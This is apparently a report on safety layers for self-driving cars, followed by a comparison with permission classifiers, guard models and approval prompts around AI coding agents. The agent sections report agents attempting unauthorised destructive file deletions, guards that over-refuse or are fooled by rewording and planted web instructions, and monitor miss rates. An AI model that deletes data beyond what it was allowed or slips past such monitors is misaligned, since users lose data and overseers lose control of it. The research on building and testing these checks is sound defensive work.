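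On 24 November 2026 NHTSA proposed moving the deadline for most manufacturers from September 2029 to September 2031. Early tests of 2025 models had shown that cars still did not consistently avoid contact at high speed and in low light. The agency's administrator, Jonathan Morrison, said the technology "has not progressed as much as expected". The agency had been much more confident in 2024. The proposal would also clarify how much test speeds may vary and add a way to check that cars detect their own malfunctions. The 2029 deadline stands until NHTSA makes the proposal final.

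Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety's *Statement on NHTSA Decision to Extend Compliance Deadline for AEB Rule* (2026) called the delay unnecessary, noting that 90% of new cars already have some form of AEB, but that figure includes systems that work well only at low speed. IIHS's *Automakers meet final goal of automatic braking commitment* (2026) reports that carmakers have also completed a voluntary commitment to fit AEB to nearly all vehicles up to 10,000 pounds, the last of them with vehicles built in the year to August 2026. But the performance they promised covers speeds only up to about 25 mph, and the cars in Tempe, San Antonio and Philadelphia were all travelling much faster.

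## Safety layers for automated cars and what they assume about perception

A safety layer is a separate mechanism that can check, limit or override whatever is driving a car. The most familiar example is automatic emergency braking, which normally backs up a human driver. When learned software drives instead, engineers want a layer that can check all its decisions, including the decision to keep going. Some of these layers come with a mathematical proof that the car will not cause a collision, but the proofs assume that perception has supplied the correct positions and speeds.

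### A complex driver with a simple backup

Lui Sha of the University of Illinois pioneered Simplex, a design that many later safety layers build on. As Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues explain in *Synergistic Simplex* (2026), it pairs a complex, high-performance controller that nobody can fully verify with a simple one that engineers can verify. The complex controller runs the machine while its state is well inside a safe region. When the state nears the edge of that region, a switch gives control to the simple one. The complex controller can therefore be opaque, because the safety argument doesn't depend on it.

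The timing of the switch matters as much as the quality of the backup. A car travelling at 20 metres per second (45 mph) that can brake at 5 m/s² needs 40 metres to stop. If the switch acts when an obstacle is 35 metres away, the car will hit it even if the backup controller is perfect.

In the related doer-and-checker pattern, the doer, which may be a neural network, proposes a path for the next few seconds. The checker tests that path, rather than the current state, against fixed limits, and the car follows it only if it passes. *Mosaic* (2026) describes a version with two doers, one learned and one rule-based. If neither produces an acceptable path, the car makes an emergency stop, which does not have to pass the check.

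Exempting the stop makes sense because the designers need some action that is always available. But then nothing checks whether stopping is safe, and in a fast lane it may not be. The stop originally used a deceleration of 4.05 m/s², the simulator's threshold for a comfortable ride. At that rate, a car needs about 49 metres to stop from 45 mph. *Mosaic* uses stronger braking. Uber's jerk limit in Tempe had a similar flaw, since it kept braking gradual in situations where comfort no longer mattered.

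### A following distance with a proof

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) is a set of rules for deciding when a car must brake or give way. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) developed it at Mobileye, a supplier of driver-assistance technology, and described it in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*. They aimed for a car that never causes a crash, but accepted that no car can guarantee never to be in one, because a car boxed in on a motorway cannot stop others from hitting it.

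The best-known part is the minimum distance to a vehicle ahead:

d<sub>min</sub> = v<sub>r</sub>ρ + ½aρ² + (v<sub>r</sub> + aρ)² / 2b<sub>r</sub> − v<sub>f</sub>² / 2b<sub>f</sub>

Here v<sub>r</sub> and v<sub>f</sub> are the speeds of the rear and front cars, ρ is the response time, and *a* is the rear car's maximum acceleration during that time. The rear car then brakes at b<sub>r</sub> or harder. The front car brakes at b<sub>f</sub> at most. If the result is negative, the minimum distance is zero.

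Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 metres per second. For illustration, also assume a response time of 0.5 seconds, acceleration of up to 2 m/s², and braking of at least 5 m/s² by the rear car and at most 8 m/s² by the front car.

| Part of the formula | Calculation | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| Travel during the response time | 20 × 0.5 + ½ × 2 × 0.5² | 10.25 m |
| Rear car's braking distance, from 21 m/s | 21² / (2 × 5) | 44.1 m |
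| Front car's braking distance, subtracted | 20² / (2 × 8) | 25 m |
| Minimum gap | 10.25 + 44.1 − 25 | about 29 m |

When the gap falls below 29 metres, RSS classes the situation as dangerous. The rear car may accelerate at no more than *a* during the response time, and must then brake at b<sub>r</sub> or harder until the gap is safe again or the car has stopped.

The proof follows from how Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues chose the distance. When the gap first becomes dangerous, it is still just long enough for the required response to prevent a collision, even if the front car brakes at the maximum rate assumed in the formula. The rear car keeps responding until the gap is safe or the car has stopped, and the same reasoning applies the next time the gap becomes dangerous. The car can calculate this separately for each vehicle around it and follow the strictest result.

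*Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) verified the longitudinal part of RSS with KeYmaera X, a program that checks proofs about moving systems, and converted the verified model into code in a way that preserves the proof. If cars move as the model assumes, this rules out mistakes in the algebra and in its translation to software.

Setting the values still involves a judgement about other drivers. If engineers assume the front car never brakes harder than 6 m/s², the minimum gap falls from 29 to 21 metres. A driver who brakes at 8 m/s² can then cause a collision that the proof does not cover. If they assume the front car could stop instantly, the gap rises to 54 metres, and Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues warned that such caution would prevent normal traffic flow. They wanted regulators to help set the values.

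| Design | What goes in | What triggers it | What it does | What its guarantee assumes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simplex | The machine's current state, such as its speed and distance from an obstacle | The state nears the edge of the region the backup can handle | Gives control to the simple controller | The measured state is right, and the backup and switch work |
| Doer and checker | A proposed path and the current list of objects | The path breaks a fixed limit | Rejects the path and uses another, or stops | The list is complete and accurate, and the fallback is safe |
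| RSS | Positions and speeds of the car and of other road users | A gap falls below the minimum | Limits acceleration, then requires braking | The measurements are right, and nobody brakes or accelerates more than assumed |

### A correct rule with a false speed

All these guarantees assume that the car's measurements are right. Given that assumption, a proof can show that the car will not cause a collision, but it cannot show that the measurements are right.

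Suppose a rule requires a car to brake if a person crossing will be in its path when it arrives. The car is travelling at 20 metres per second and is 60 metres away from a woman who is 3 metres to the left of its path and walking towards the path at 1.4 metres per second. The car would arrive in 3 seconds, and by then she would be 1.2 metres inside the path, so the rule requires braking. With a half-second response and braking at 5 m/s², the car stops in 50 metres, 10 metres short of her.

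Perception might instead report her position correctly but her speed as zero, as Uber's software in effect did in Tempe after a change of label. A person standing 3 metres from the path will not be in it 3 seconds later, so the rule correctly allows the car to continue, and a theorem prover would detect no error in the rule. If the false speed persists, the rule requires braking only when she steps into the path, with about 17 metres left. With the same response and braking, the car would then slow only from 45 to about 41 mph.

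The same error does not cause a crash when perception reports a moving vehicle ahead as stationary. The RSS formula then requires a gap of 54 metres instead of 29, so the car brakes needlessly. An average accuracy score for speed would count the error equally in both cases. *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving* (2021) describes a better test, which compares the actions a rule permits given the perceived world with those it permits given the true one. An action permitted only in the perceived world is potentially dangerous, as driving on is in the case of the woman beside the road.

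Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026), in *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, measured how much perception matters to a car with such a rule. They simulated cruise control and lane keeping with three controllers, three road shapes and six kinds of weather, using the RSS formula for emergency braking. All 54 combinations were safe when the simulator supplied true positions. When the same controllers received positions from learned perception instead, and only the inputs changed, the car hit the vehicle ahead or left its lane in 45 combinations. It stayed safe only in the nine with clear weather. The researchers chose the other five kinds of weather because they were hard for perception, so 45 out of 54 is not a realistic failure rate.

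### Checks that need no label

A car can avoid a stationary obstacle without knowing what it is. *Perception Simplex* (Bansal, Kim and colleagues, 2022) expresses this mathematically. A car avoids a collision if it never enters the combined space that the obstacles occupy, and that space stays the same however the software labels or divides them.

The checker works directly on lidar distances. It follows each vertical column of laser points outwards from the car and calculates the slope between neighbouring points. On a flat road the slope stays close to zero. Where the slope jumps by more than 10 degrees, the checker marks an obstacle, whether the cause is a lorry, a bicycle or something no classifier has been trained on. If the main software has not reported the obstacle and the car could hit it within the time the car needs to stop, the car brakes.

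The researchers tested the detection method on Waymo recordings of 16 clear-weather scenes, which contained 7,565 instances of an obstacle that posed a collision risk. An automatic comparison suggested that the method had missed 163 of them. After inspecting each by hand, the researchers attributed 153 to inaccurate reference labels. In the other ten, the method had split a single vehicle into two boxes, so they counted no real misses. If the instances were independent, the true miss rate would probably be below 1 in 2,500, but many show the same object in successive frames, so the evidence is weaker than the total suggests.

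Because the method is simple geometry, the researchers could also prove how tall an obstacle must be for the checker to detect it at a given distance. The detection distance limits how fast the car can travel and still be guaranteed to stop. In their simulation, the limit was 17.7 metres per second (40 mph) for a stationary obstacle as tall as the back of a saloon car, while the Tempe car was travelling at about 45 mph.

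Better sensors raise the limit. The lidar in the Waymo recordings could reliably detect obstacles half a metre tall up to 75 metres away, which by the same formula allows about 75 mph. But haze can cut a lidar's range tenfold, which would lower the limit to about 23 mph. To maintain the guarantee, a car must therefore slow down a great deal in poor weather, as careful human drivers do.

Thin objects are another weakness. If that lidar's 64 beams were evenly spaced, neighbouring beams would be about 17 centimetres apart at 30 metres, and a chain across a driveway could hang between them. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* covers collisions between Waymo's cars and chains, gates and similar barriers, none of which caused injuries. Waymo attributed the collisions to how its system had detected or responded to the object, and gaps between beams were not necessarily the cause.

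In the Tempe crash, Uber's software tracked Herzberg throughout but predicted the wrong path. *Perception Simplex*, which lists Tempe among the crashes that motivated its design, describes it slightly inaccurately as a case in which changing labels made the software ignore a pedestrian's existence. The published checker intervenes only when the main software has failed to report an obstacle, so it would probably have done nothing in Tempe. Its guarantee also covers only obstacles that are stationary or moving away. A check that calculated Herzberg's movement from successive lidar positions, without using any label, would have addressed the failure.

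A label-free check can make the car brake needlessly, because geometry alone does not show which lane an obstacle is in. In the 2026 study, Bansal and colleagues made a simulated car's learned driver miss a stationary obstacle and ran each combination below ten times.

| | Obstacle in the car's lane | Obstacle in the next lane |
|---|---|---|
| No checker | Collided every time | Finished every run |
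| Label-free checker | Stopped safely every time | Finished 10% of runs |
| Label-free checker with lane information | Stopped safely every time | Finished 70% of runs |

In the study, each run ended when the car stopped, though a real car could have set off again. The figures for the next lane therefore measure how often the car avoided an unnecessary stop, not how often it would have been stranded.

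The improvement from 10% to 70% came from using the learned driver's own estimate of where the lanes were. The car braked for an obstacle in its own lane but only released the accelerator for one in the next lane. Designers normally keep learned outputs out of the safety layer. The researchers proved that using one does not weaken the original guarantee if that output and obstacle detection do not depend on each other. This condition concerns how the software's parts are connected, so heavy rain could still spoil lane detection and obstacle detection at the same time. The researchers acknowledge that the guarantee does not cover the failure of both.

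The lane rule would also have worked poorly in the Tempe crash. Herzberg spent more than two seconds crossing the lane next to the car's, and during that time the rule would only have made the car ease off the accelerator. The study assumes that all obstacles are stationary and does not claim to handle someone walking across the road.

### Passing the uncertainty to the rule

Engineers can instead give the rule a range of possible values and require it to be safe for all of them. In the RSS example, the minimum gap was 29 metres. Suppose perception reports a gap of 32 metres but could be wrong by 4. Under a rule that uses the reported figure, the car continues. Under a rule that allows for the error, the gap could be as small as 28 metres, so the car brakes. The drawback is that the car must keep a reported gap of at least 33 metres to avoid braking.

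Miao and colleagues tested this idea on the 45 unsafe combinations. They trained a second network on about 5,000 pairs of true and perceived positions to estimate all the situations that could have produced a given perception output. The controller then acted on the most dangerous of these situations. This made 33 of the 45 combinations (73%) safe, and journeys took only 2.8% longer on average.

In the other 12, the true situation lay outside the estimated range. On test data, the range contained the truth 91.2% of the time. A learned model also produced this range, and the proof that the method is safe holds only when the range is right. The method replaces the assumption that perception is accurate with the assumption that its errors stay within the estimated range, which is easier to satisfy but still needs evidence.

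The method causes more unnecessary braking on city streets. Suppose the woman 3 metres from the car's path really is standing still, but her reported speed could be wrong by 1.5 metres per second. She might then be in the path within 2 seconds, so the car has to slow down for her and for almost everyone else on the pavement. *Dynamic Risk Management in Cyber Physical Systems* (2024) found more generally that the uncertainty of learned perception is often so high that a system using it would take precautions too often. It therefore suggests giving responsibility for safety to other, redundant channels.

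### Separate sensors and a longer memory

A backup that uses the same perception as the main driving system will usually share its mistakes. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues proposed using at least two independent sensing subsystems for every object, which greatly reduces the testing needed. Their target was one fatal accident per billion hours of driving. Testing this directly would take about 30 billion miles at 30 mph, and engineers would have to start again after every change to the planning software. But if two independent subsystems each fail in about one hour out of 32,000, both will fail in the same hour about once in a billion hours. Engineers can measure each subsystem's failure rate with around 100,000 hours of recordings.

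The calculation depends heavily on the subsystems failing independently. If just 1% of each subsystem's failures have a shared cause, such as spray from a wet road, both fail together about once in 3.2 million hours, some 300 times the target rate. Few engineers could confidently rule out an overlap that small.

Separate sensors also need a rule for when they disagree. A car that brakes when either subsystem detects a hazard will have more false alarms, while one that brakes only when both agree will miss more hazards, as in the Williston crash.

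Keeping an object's past positions requires no extra sensors. Suppose each measurement of a person's position is typically wrong by 10 centimetres. A speed calculated from two readings a tenth of a second apart is typically wrong by 1.4 metres per second, which is an ordinary walking pace. If the readings are a full second apart, the error falls to 0.14 metres per second, and the software can easily tell a walker from someone standing still. A safety layer that keeps old positions even when an object's label changes will therefore have a usable speed at moments when a system like Uber's in Tempe would have none.

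But the memory can be wrong. If the tracker confuses two people, it assigns one person's movement to the other. If someone has left the road, the car may brake for a person who is no longer there.

### Waymo's learned checker

Developers now disagree about how much of this structure a car needs. In an end-to-end system, one neural network turns camera images or other sensor data directly into steering and braking, without a separate list of labelled objects. Waymo (2026) argues that pure end-to-end systems risk "black box failures", in which it is hard to understand how the system reached a decision. The company favours fewer models but says it has kept an independent validation layer in the car, which monitors every path its driving software proposes. It calls this choice "non-negotiable" for cars without a human driver.

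This follows the doer-and-checker pattern, except that Waymo describes its checker as AI-based too. A learned checker can recognise situations that no engineer thought to write a rule for. But engineers cannot prove how it will behave in the way they can for the RSS formula or the lidar geometry, so Waymo has to show by testing that it is reliable. Its independence from the software it monitors depends on whether the two share sensors, training data or parts of a network.

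Waymo's *Demonstrably safe AI for autonomous driving* (2025) describes a single foundation model, a large general-purpose network, that underlies the company's driving software, its simulator and a "Critic" that evaluates the driving. Waymo presents this sharing as a strength because an improvement in one system can benefit the others, but a blind spot in the shared model could also spread to all three.

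Srikanth Thirumalai, who heads Waymo's onboard software, told Axios that "even the best AI models with trillions of parameters still hallucinate" and that a car cannot reload and try again (*Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving*, 2026). He also said competitors' growing reliance on single end-to-end systems introduces risks, a conclusion in which Waymo has a commercial interest. The company reports more than 200 million autonomous miles, which is evidence about its whole system but does not show how much the checker contributes.

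### Would fewer hand-written rules be safer?

There is a good case for using fewer rules, because engineers write each one for certain situations and the rules then interact in situations nobody considered. A system with 100 rules has 4,950 pairs of rules, plus larger combinations. Rules can also discard useful information, as the reset in Tempe did. A network trained on complete journeys has no such rule and might have learned that people walking into a road usually keep walking.

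A change to one part of a driving system can make another part unsafe, as in Waymo's recent school-bus recall. US drivers must generally stop for a school bus with flashing red lights or an extended stop arm. Waymo's software had a feature to keep its cars from obstructing priority vehicles, which included school buses. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which sets out Waymo's account, this feature caused no problem at school buses until an August 2025 release changed how the software predicted other road users' intentions. After that release, the software could classify a car waiting for a school bus as being in the bus's way and drive it past while children might be crossing.

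Waymo identified 12 traffic citations related to the fault and no collisions. The filing does not state whether engineers wrote the feature as a rule or trained it. Either way, the feature had worked acceptably with the old predictions and failed with the new ones, so it needed to be tested again when the predictions changed.

The case for keeping rules is that people can find and correct faults in them. After the first known school-bus incident, on 22 September 2025, Waymo's engineers identified the behaviour in October. On 5 November they began installing a correction that prioritised staying stopped for a school bus over getting out of its way. An end-to-end network may have no single feature to correct, so developers might have to retrain it and then check that nothing else has become worse.

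In simulation, a rule-based planner can still outscore a learned one. *Mosaic* reports that in nuPlan, a widely used simulator, the rule-based PDM-Closed scored 92 and the learned Diffusion Planner scored 82 when other traffic reacted to the car (higher is better). On interPlan, a harder set of situations, they scored 41 and 25. However, the nuPlan simulator normally gives planners a list of objects, so neither kind faces the perception errors that mattered in the fatal crashes.

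End-to-end networks are also harder to combine with a checker. In Bansal and colleagues' 2026 study, the checker could only override the end-to-end driver, because the network had no input through which the checker could report an obstacle and request a new plan. In a separate test with a conventional planner that had such an input, the car completed 29 of 39 runs instead of stopping for the obstacle. Developers could build one into an end-to-end network, but they would have to plan for it from the start.

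It is probably best to give the car few rules about how to drive and a small number of strict rules about what it must never do. A driving rule has to be right in every ordinary situation, whereas a rule in a safety layer can stay inactive most of the time. But every new layer also needs a rule for when it takes over.

Correcting a known fault may not be enough either. On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles because most of the school-bus incidents reported to it had happened after Waymo finished installing its correction, according to International Business Times' *Waymo's Driverless Cars Have a School Bus Problem* (2026). The school district in Austin, Texas, documented 19 incidents during the 2025 school year. Reuters reported in *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) that NHTSA will assess whether the correction was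 adequate and what caused the incidents.

In one of the later cases, a Waymo car in Austin stopped on 12 January 2026 for a school bus that was picking up children, according to the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). The car sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past with the bus's stop arms still extended. Five other vehicles, all ordinary passenger cars, also passed the bus. Nobody was hit, and the NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause.

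## Rule layers around other learned systems, such as software agents

Software agents, like the Waymo car in Austin, often ask a person before they act. An agent is a language model connected to tools that let it edit files, run commands and send messages. Its output is learned and can vary, as a car's perception does, and engineers surround it with rules that determine which of its proposed actions take effect. Some lessons from the crashes may therefore apply to agents. Measurements from 2025 and 2026 support several of these lessons, while others rest only on analogy.

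### How a safeguard handles one deletion

A language model can delete a file only by writing a command that an ordinary program, called a harness, carries out. Engineers can add checks before the command runs. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a common order for these checks: rules that always block, then rules that always allow, then a person who decides the remaining cases.

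Suppose a user asks an agent to clear old logs from a project but keep everything from the March audit. The agent moves some audit files into a folder called "old" and, an hour later, proposes to delete that folder.

1. The harness holds the command before it runs.
2. A written condition checks whether the command deletes anything. It does, so the command needs a closer look.
3. A learned classifier estimates the chance that the user did not authorise this. The user did ask for old files to go, so it puts the chance at 20%.
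4. An action rule turns that number into a response. Here it allows anything below 10%, blocks anything above 60% and asks the user about the rest. It could also delay the deletion by moving the folder to a holding area.
5. The user sees "Delete folder old?" and approves.

The audit files are gone. The classifier handled perception, the two thresholds were the action rule, and the user had the same role as the operator in Tempe.

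*AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) introduced a language for writing such rules. Each rule has a trigger, a condition to check and a response. The response can be to stop, ask the user, make the model reconsider or carry out a preset action. In tests on a robot agent, hand-written rules stopped every hazardous task in ten categories, such as fire and electric shock. The share of safe tasks the robot completed fell slightly, from 58.6% to 54.3%.

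Wang and colleagues also tested the language on driving software. One rule increases the following distance when the vehicle ahead is closer than 10 metres. With hand-written rules, the car obeyed the law in all eight test scenarios. But the rules assume that the distance from perception is correct, as do the proofs behind other safety layers. When a language model wrote the rules, they worked in five of the eight scenarios. One of the model's rules made the car stop suddenly for any obstacle within five metres. For coding agents, some machine-written rules against deleting critical files covered only the files named in the examples.

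### When harmless rewording changes the verdict

In Tempe, the software kept changing its label for Elaine Herzberg. Guard models, which rate text as safe or unsafe, can be similarly unstable. Pinneri and Louizos (2025), in *Guarding the Meaning*, reworded chatbot responses without changing their meaning and ran them through six guards. One guard gave "I am sorry, I cannot answer that" a safety score of 0.98 and "I cannot engage in unsafe conversations" a score of 0.41, which counts as unsafe.

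| Guard's rating of the original | Share of responses for which at least one rewording changed the verdict |
|---|---|
| Clearly unsafe | 36% to 75%, depending on the guard |
| Borderline | 24% to 83% |
| Clearly safe | Under 1% |

The top row is probably based on few examples, since several guards scored round figures such as 50%, 60% and 75%. A small language model both wrote the rewordings and checked that they kept the meaning, so some may not have been harmless.

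Pinneri and Louizos then trained the guards to give every version of a response the same score, which cut the average rate of changed verdicts by 45% to 81%. Using the plain average as the target score often gave the steadiest verdicts, but it made the guards less accurate because they drifted towards rating everything safe. The training also transferred imperfectly to unfamiliar styles such as legalese and pirate talk, where "clearly safe" verdicts became less stable in two of the larger guards.

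Wording also affects when a monitor intervenes. In *PASTABench*, Sun, Zhou and colleagues (2026) gave language models step-by-step records of agents heading into danger and replaced words such as "knife" and "transfer" with neutral ones. With the original wording, Gemini 2.5 Pro often stopped the agent before there was any sign of danger. Neutral wording shifted its intervention to the right moment in 115 of the 1,139 records.

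*RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (2025) examines how a guardrail's verdicts change when a system adds retrieved documents to a request. It counts changes that make a correct verdict wrong separately from those that correct a wrong one.

Measurements support the lesson that verdicts can change for no good reason. But none of these studies tested a guard that discards its history when a verdict changes, as the system in Tempe did, so that part of the comparison is only an analogy.

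### Judging each step afresh

A guard that examines only the command to delete the folder "old" cannot detect that it contains audit files. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) tested a monitor on 80 violations that can be recognized only from earlier steps. The monitor caught 69 when it kept a running record of where each file's contents had come from, and 16 without the accumulated record. The cases were variants of 16 scripted scenarios, so they provide weaker evidence than 80 independent cases would, but the gap is very large.

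*MobileGrail* (2026) found the same effect in a guard for agents that operate phone apps. Without its stored record of the task, the guard's catch rate fell by 10 percentage points and its false-alarm rate rose by 15. The study also tested the guard on 35 pairs of identical actions, where the user had authorised only one action in each pair. The guard judged both actions correctly in 22 pairs with the full record, but in only 7 without the part that described the task. A stricter threshold could not have fixed this, because it would have treated both actions in a pair alike.

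A rule that can read earlier steps may still give little protection if it does not work out the situation they led to. In *LatentRiskBench* (2026), such a rule scored 0.92 on a measure of remaining risk, where 1.00 means no protection, while a guard that reasoned about the whole sequence scored 0.39. The benefit of seeing earlier steps can also be modest. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) compared monitors with and without history on nine models, using harmful requests split into innocent-looking parts. History helped every model, but by at most 0.09 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

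More history can even make a guard worse. Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, has an "auto mode" in which a classifier replaces most requests for approval. According to *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the classifier sees the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations or the results of its commands. Adding those lowered its performance. Removing the user's messages reduced misses, but the classifier then blocked things the user had plainly asked for.

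The agent can also lose history. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) analysed 290 public reports of agents misusing files. In 28 of them, the user's instructions dropped out of the agent's working memory when the harness condensed a long session. This is the closest software parallel to the Tempe reset, because the record disappears while the instruction still applies. In the deletion example, the agent could lose the instruction to keep the March files.

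Measurements support this comparison more strongly than the other three. An engineer should keep a record of what the user prohibited and what has happened to each file, and preserve it when a verdict changes or a session grows long.

### Fewer needless refusals, more misses

When Anthropic built auto mode, it had to trade false alarms against misses, as Ford did with emergency braking. A fast filter, tuned to block uncertain cases, checks each action that simpler rules have not already allowed. If the filter blocks an action, a slower check reviews it. Anthropic tested the two stages on ordinary work by its staff and on 52 real cases in which the agent had attempted something dangerous that the user had not authorised.

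| | Harmless actions blocked | Dangerous actions missed |
|---|---|---|
| Fast filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Fast filter, then slower check | 0.4% | 17% |

With 52 cases, the full system's true miss rate could plausibly be between 9% and 30% (calculated from the published figures). In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as consent. For example, it could mistake "Clear old logs" for permission to delete the folder.

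Whether the slower check is worth adding depends on how bad a miss is. If 1 action in 1,000 were dangerous (an invented figure), the check would avoid about 780 needless blocks for each extra miss. A needless block usually leads to one retry, and losing a production database is surely worse than 780 retries, so the fast filter alone would be the better choice under the threshold formula for braking. But drivers switch off systems that brake needlessly, and programmers do much the same. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission checks bypassed.

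OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, has a similar reviewer. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) reported in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* that the reviewer approved 99.1% of real requests to act outside a restricted area of the computer and denied 90.3% of synthetic cases in which the agent overstepped.

Distinguishing harmful inputs from harmless ones more accurately can reduce false alarms without many more misses, as better perception can in a car. *BioFirewall* (2026) asked models to screen genetic sequences. Claude Sonnet 5 refused 83% of toxin sequences and 38% of harmless ones, while Claude Opus 4.8 refused 76% and 7%. A model may refuse without recognising a hazard, but Opus clearly separated the two groups better. Engineers can also train on the mistakes. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes early experiments that reduced false alarms by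 adding harmless topics that a previous version had refused too often.

Measurements support the trade-off, but that does not mean software safeguards generally act too late, as the cars did. Sun and colleagues tested 16 language models as monitors, most of them now superseded. On average, the models stopped the agent too early in 47% of records and too late in 0.4%.

### Approval as a habit

Users of coding agents, like Uber's operator in Tempe, supervise a system that rarely needs their intervention. They can get hundreds of approval requests in one session, and Claude Code's users approve 97% of them. Most of the requested commands are probably harmless, so the high approval rate alone is not evidence of carelessness.

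Anthropic therefore ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, who did not know what it was measuring. Partway through each session, it replaced one approval request with a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Less careful testers may also have worked through more requests, which could explain part of the drop.

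Auto mode's classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89.0%). The testers caught only six that it missed, so requiring their approval as well would have raised the total to 89.6%. Anthropic was making the case for its own product, and the testers had less at stake than programmers working on their own files, but such a wide gap is hard to explain by those factors alone.

People approve fewer unsafe agent requests when they can see the agent's earlier steps, but they still approve many. Hossain and colleagues asked 80 volunteers to approve or deny agents' requests, half of which were unsafe. Participants approved 55% of the unsafe requests with a conventional prompt, 32.5% with a full log of earlier steps, and 24% with the relevant steps linked into one statement. The difference between the last two could be due to chance. Participants took about twice as long with either form of history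 as with the conventional prompt. People would probably be less alert in real use, where unsafe requests are rare. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), most approval prompts in products show only the raw command on a single line.

People also remove approval requests. Anthropic found that about half of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written rules that approve certain commands automatically, often broad enough to allow almost anything. OpenAI warns in its developer documentation that broad rules often remove the boundary its reviewer is supposed to guard. The reviewer checks only actions that need approval to cross that boundary, so it would never see actions the rules already allow. This resembles Volvo's automatic braking, which was off whenever Uber's software controlled the car, but only by analogy.

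Measurements support the view that routine approval is a weak safeguard. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a study of software developers, suggests reserving approval for risky actions and making mistakes reversible, but leaves both ideas for future studies to test.

### Where the comparison fails

Uber's one-second hold in the Tempe crash delayed braking, which was the safe action. A software safeguard usually delays the risky action, such as deleting files, and the files stay in place while it waits. Checks are also quick, typically taking 24 milliseconds in the monitor that Hossain and colleagues built. A car at 45 mph travels about half a metre in that time, but a deletion can wait until the next morning. The argument against Uber's hold therefore does not apply to most software. More broadly, engineers should ask what a system keeps doing while it waits, but that lesson applies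 to software only by analogy.

Delaying an agent's changes to files can be a very good safeguard. Of the reports Zhong and colleagues studied that had a known outcome, 40% involved losses that were at least partly permanent. They built a file system that holds an agent's changes in a separate area until the user accepts them. In 11 tasks with hidden destructive effects, agents noticed and reversed the damage in eight, and the user could still reject the changes in the other three. These results support the use of delay, though the set of tasks was small. Holding back file changes does not help if the agent has already sent someone a password.

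Pandya, Bland and colleagues (2025) point out in *From Refusal to Recovery* that a model steering a car towards an obstacle can cause a crash by refusing to act. Their safeguard replaces a dangerous action with a safer one. To do this, it needs a measure of how far the system is from failure, which they had to define separately for each task. In driving, the measure can be the distance to an obstacle. For a shopping agent, it might be the amount by which the user's bank balance exceeds the monthly cost of living.

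Engineers can calculate a car's stopping distance, but they have no equivalent calculation for an action such as deleting files. Anthropic had a model grade harm from 0 to 10, which is useful for comparing sessions, but the grades are judgements and don't follow from physical laws. A safety layer with a provable margin, such as the minimum following distance in Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, is therefore only an analogy for most software agents.

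Software agents also face deliberate attacks, such as web pages written to mislead them, whereas a bridge that resembles a stopped car on radar does so by accident. A safeguard's miss rate on ordinary mistakes therefore does not predict how it will perform against an attacker. Engineers also cannot multiply the failure rates of two independent checks, as they might for two sensors, if someone is searching for a case in which both fail. When Trębacz and colleagues tested their reviewer separately on planted instructions, it denied 99.3% of the synthetic cases. People and other AI systems still found ways to mislead it in deliberate tests, and the researchers do not present it as a guarantee of security.
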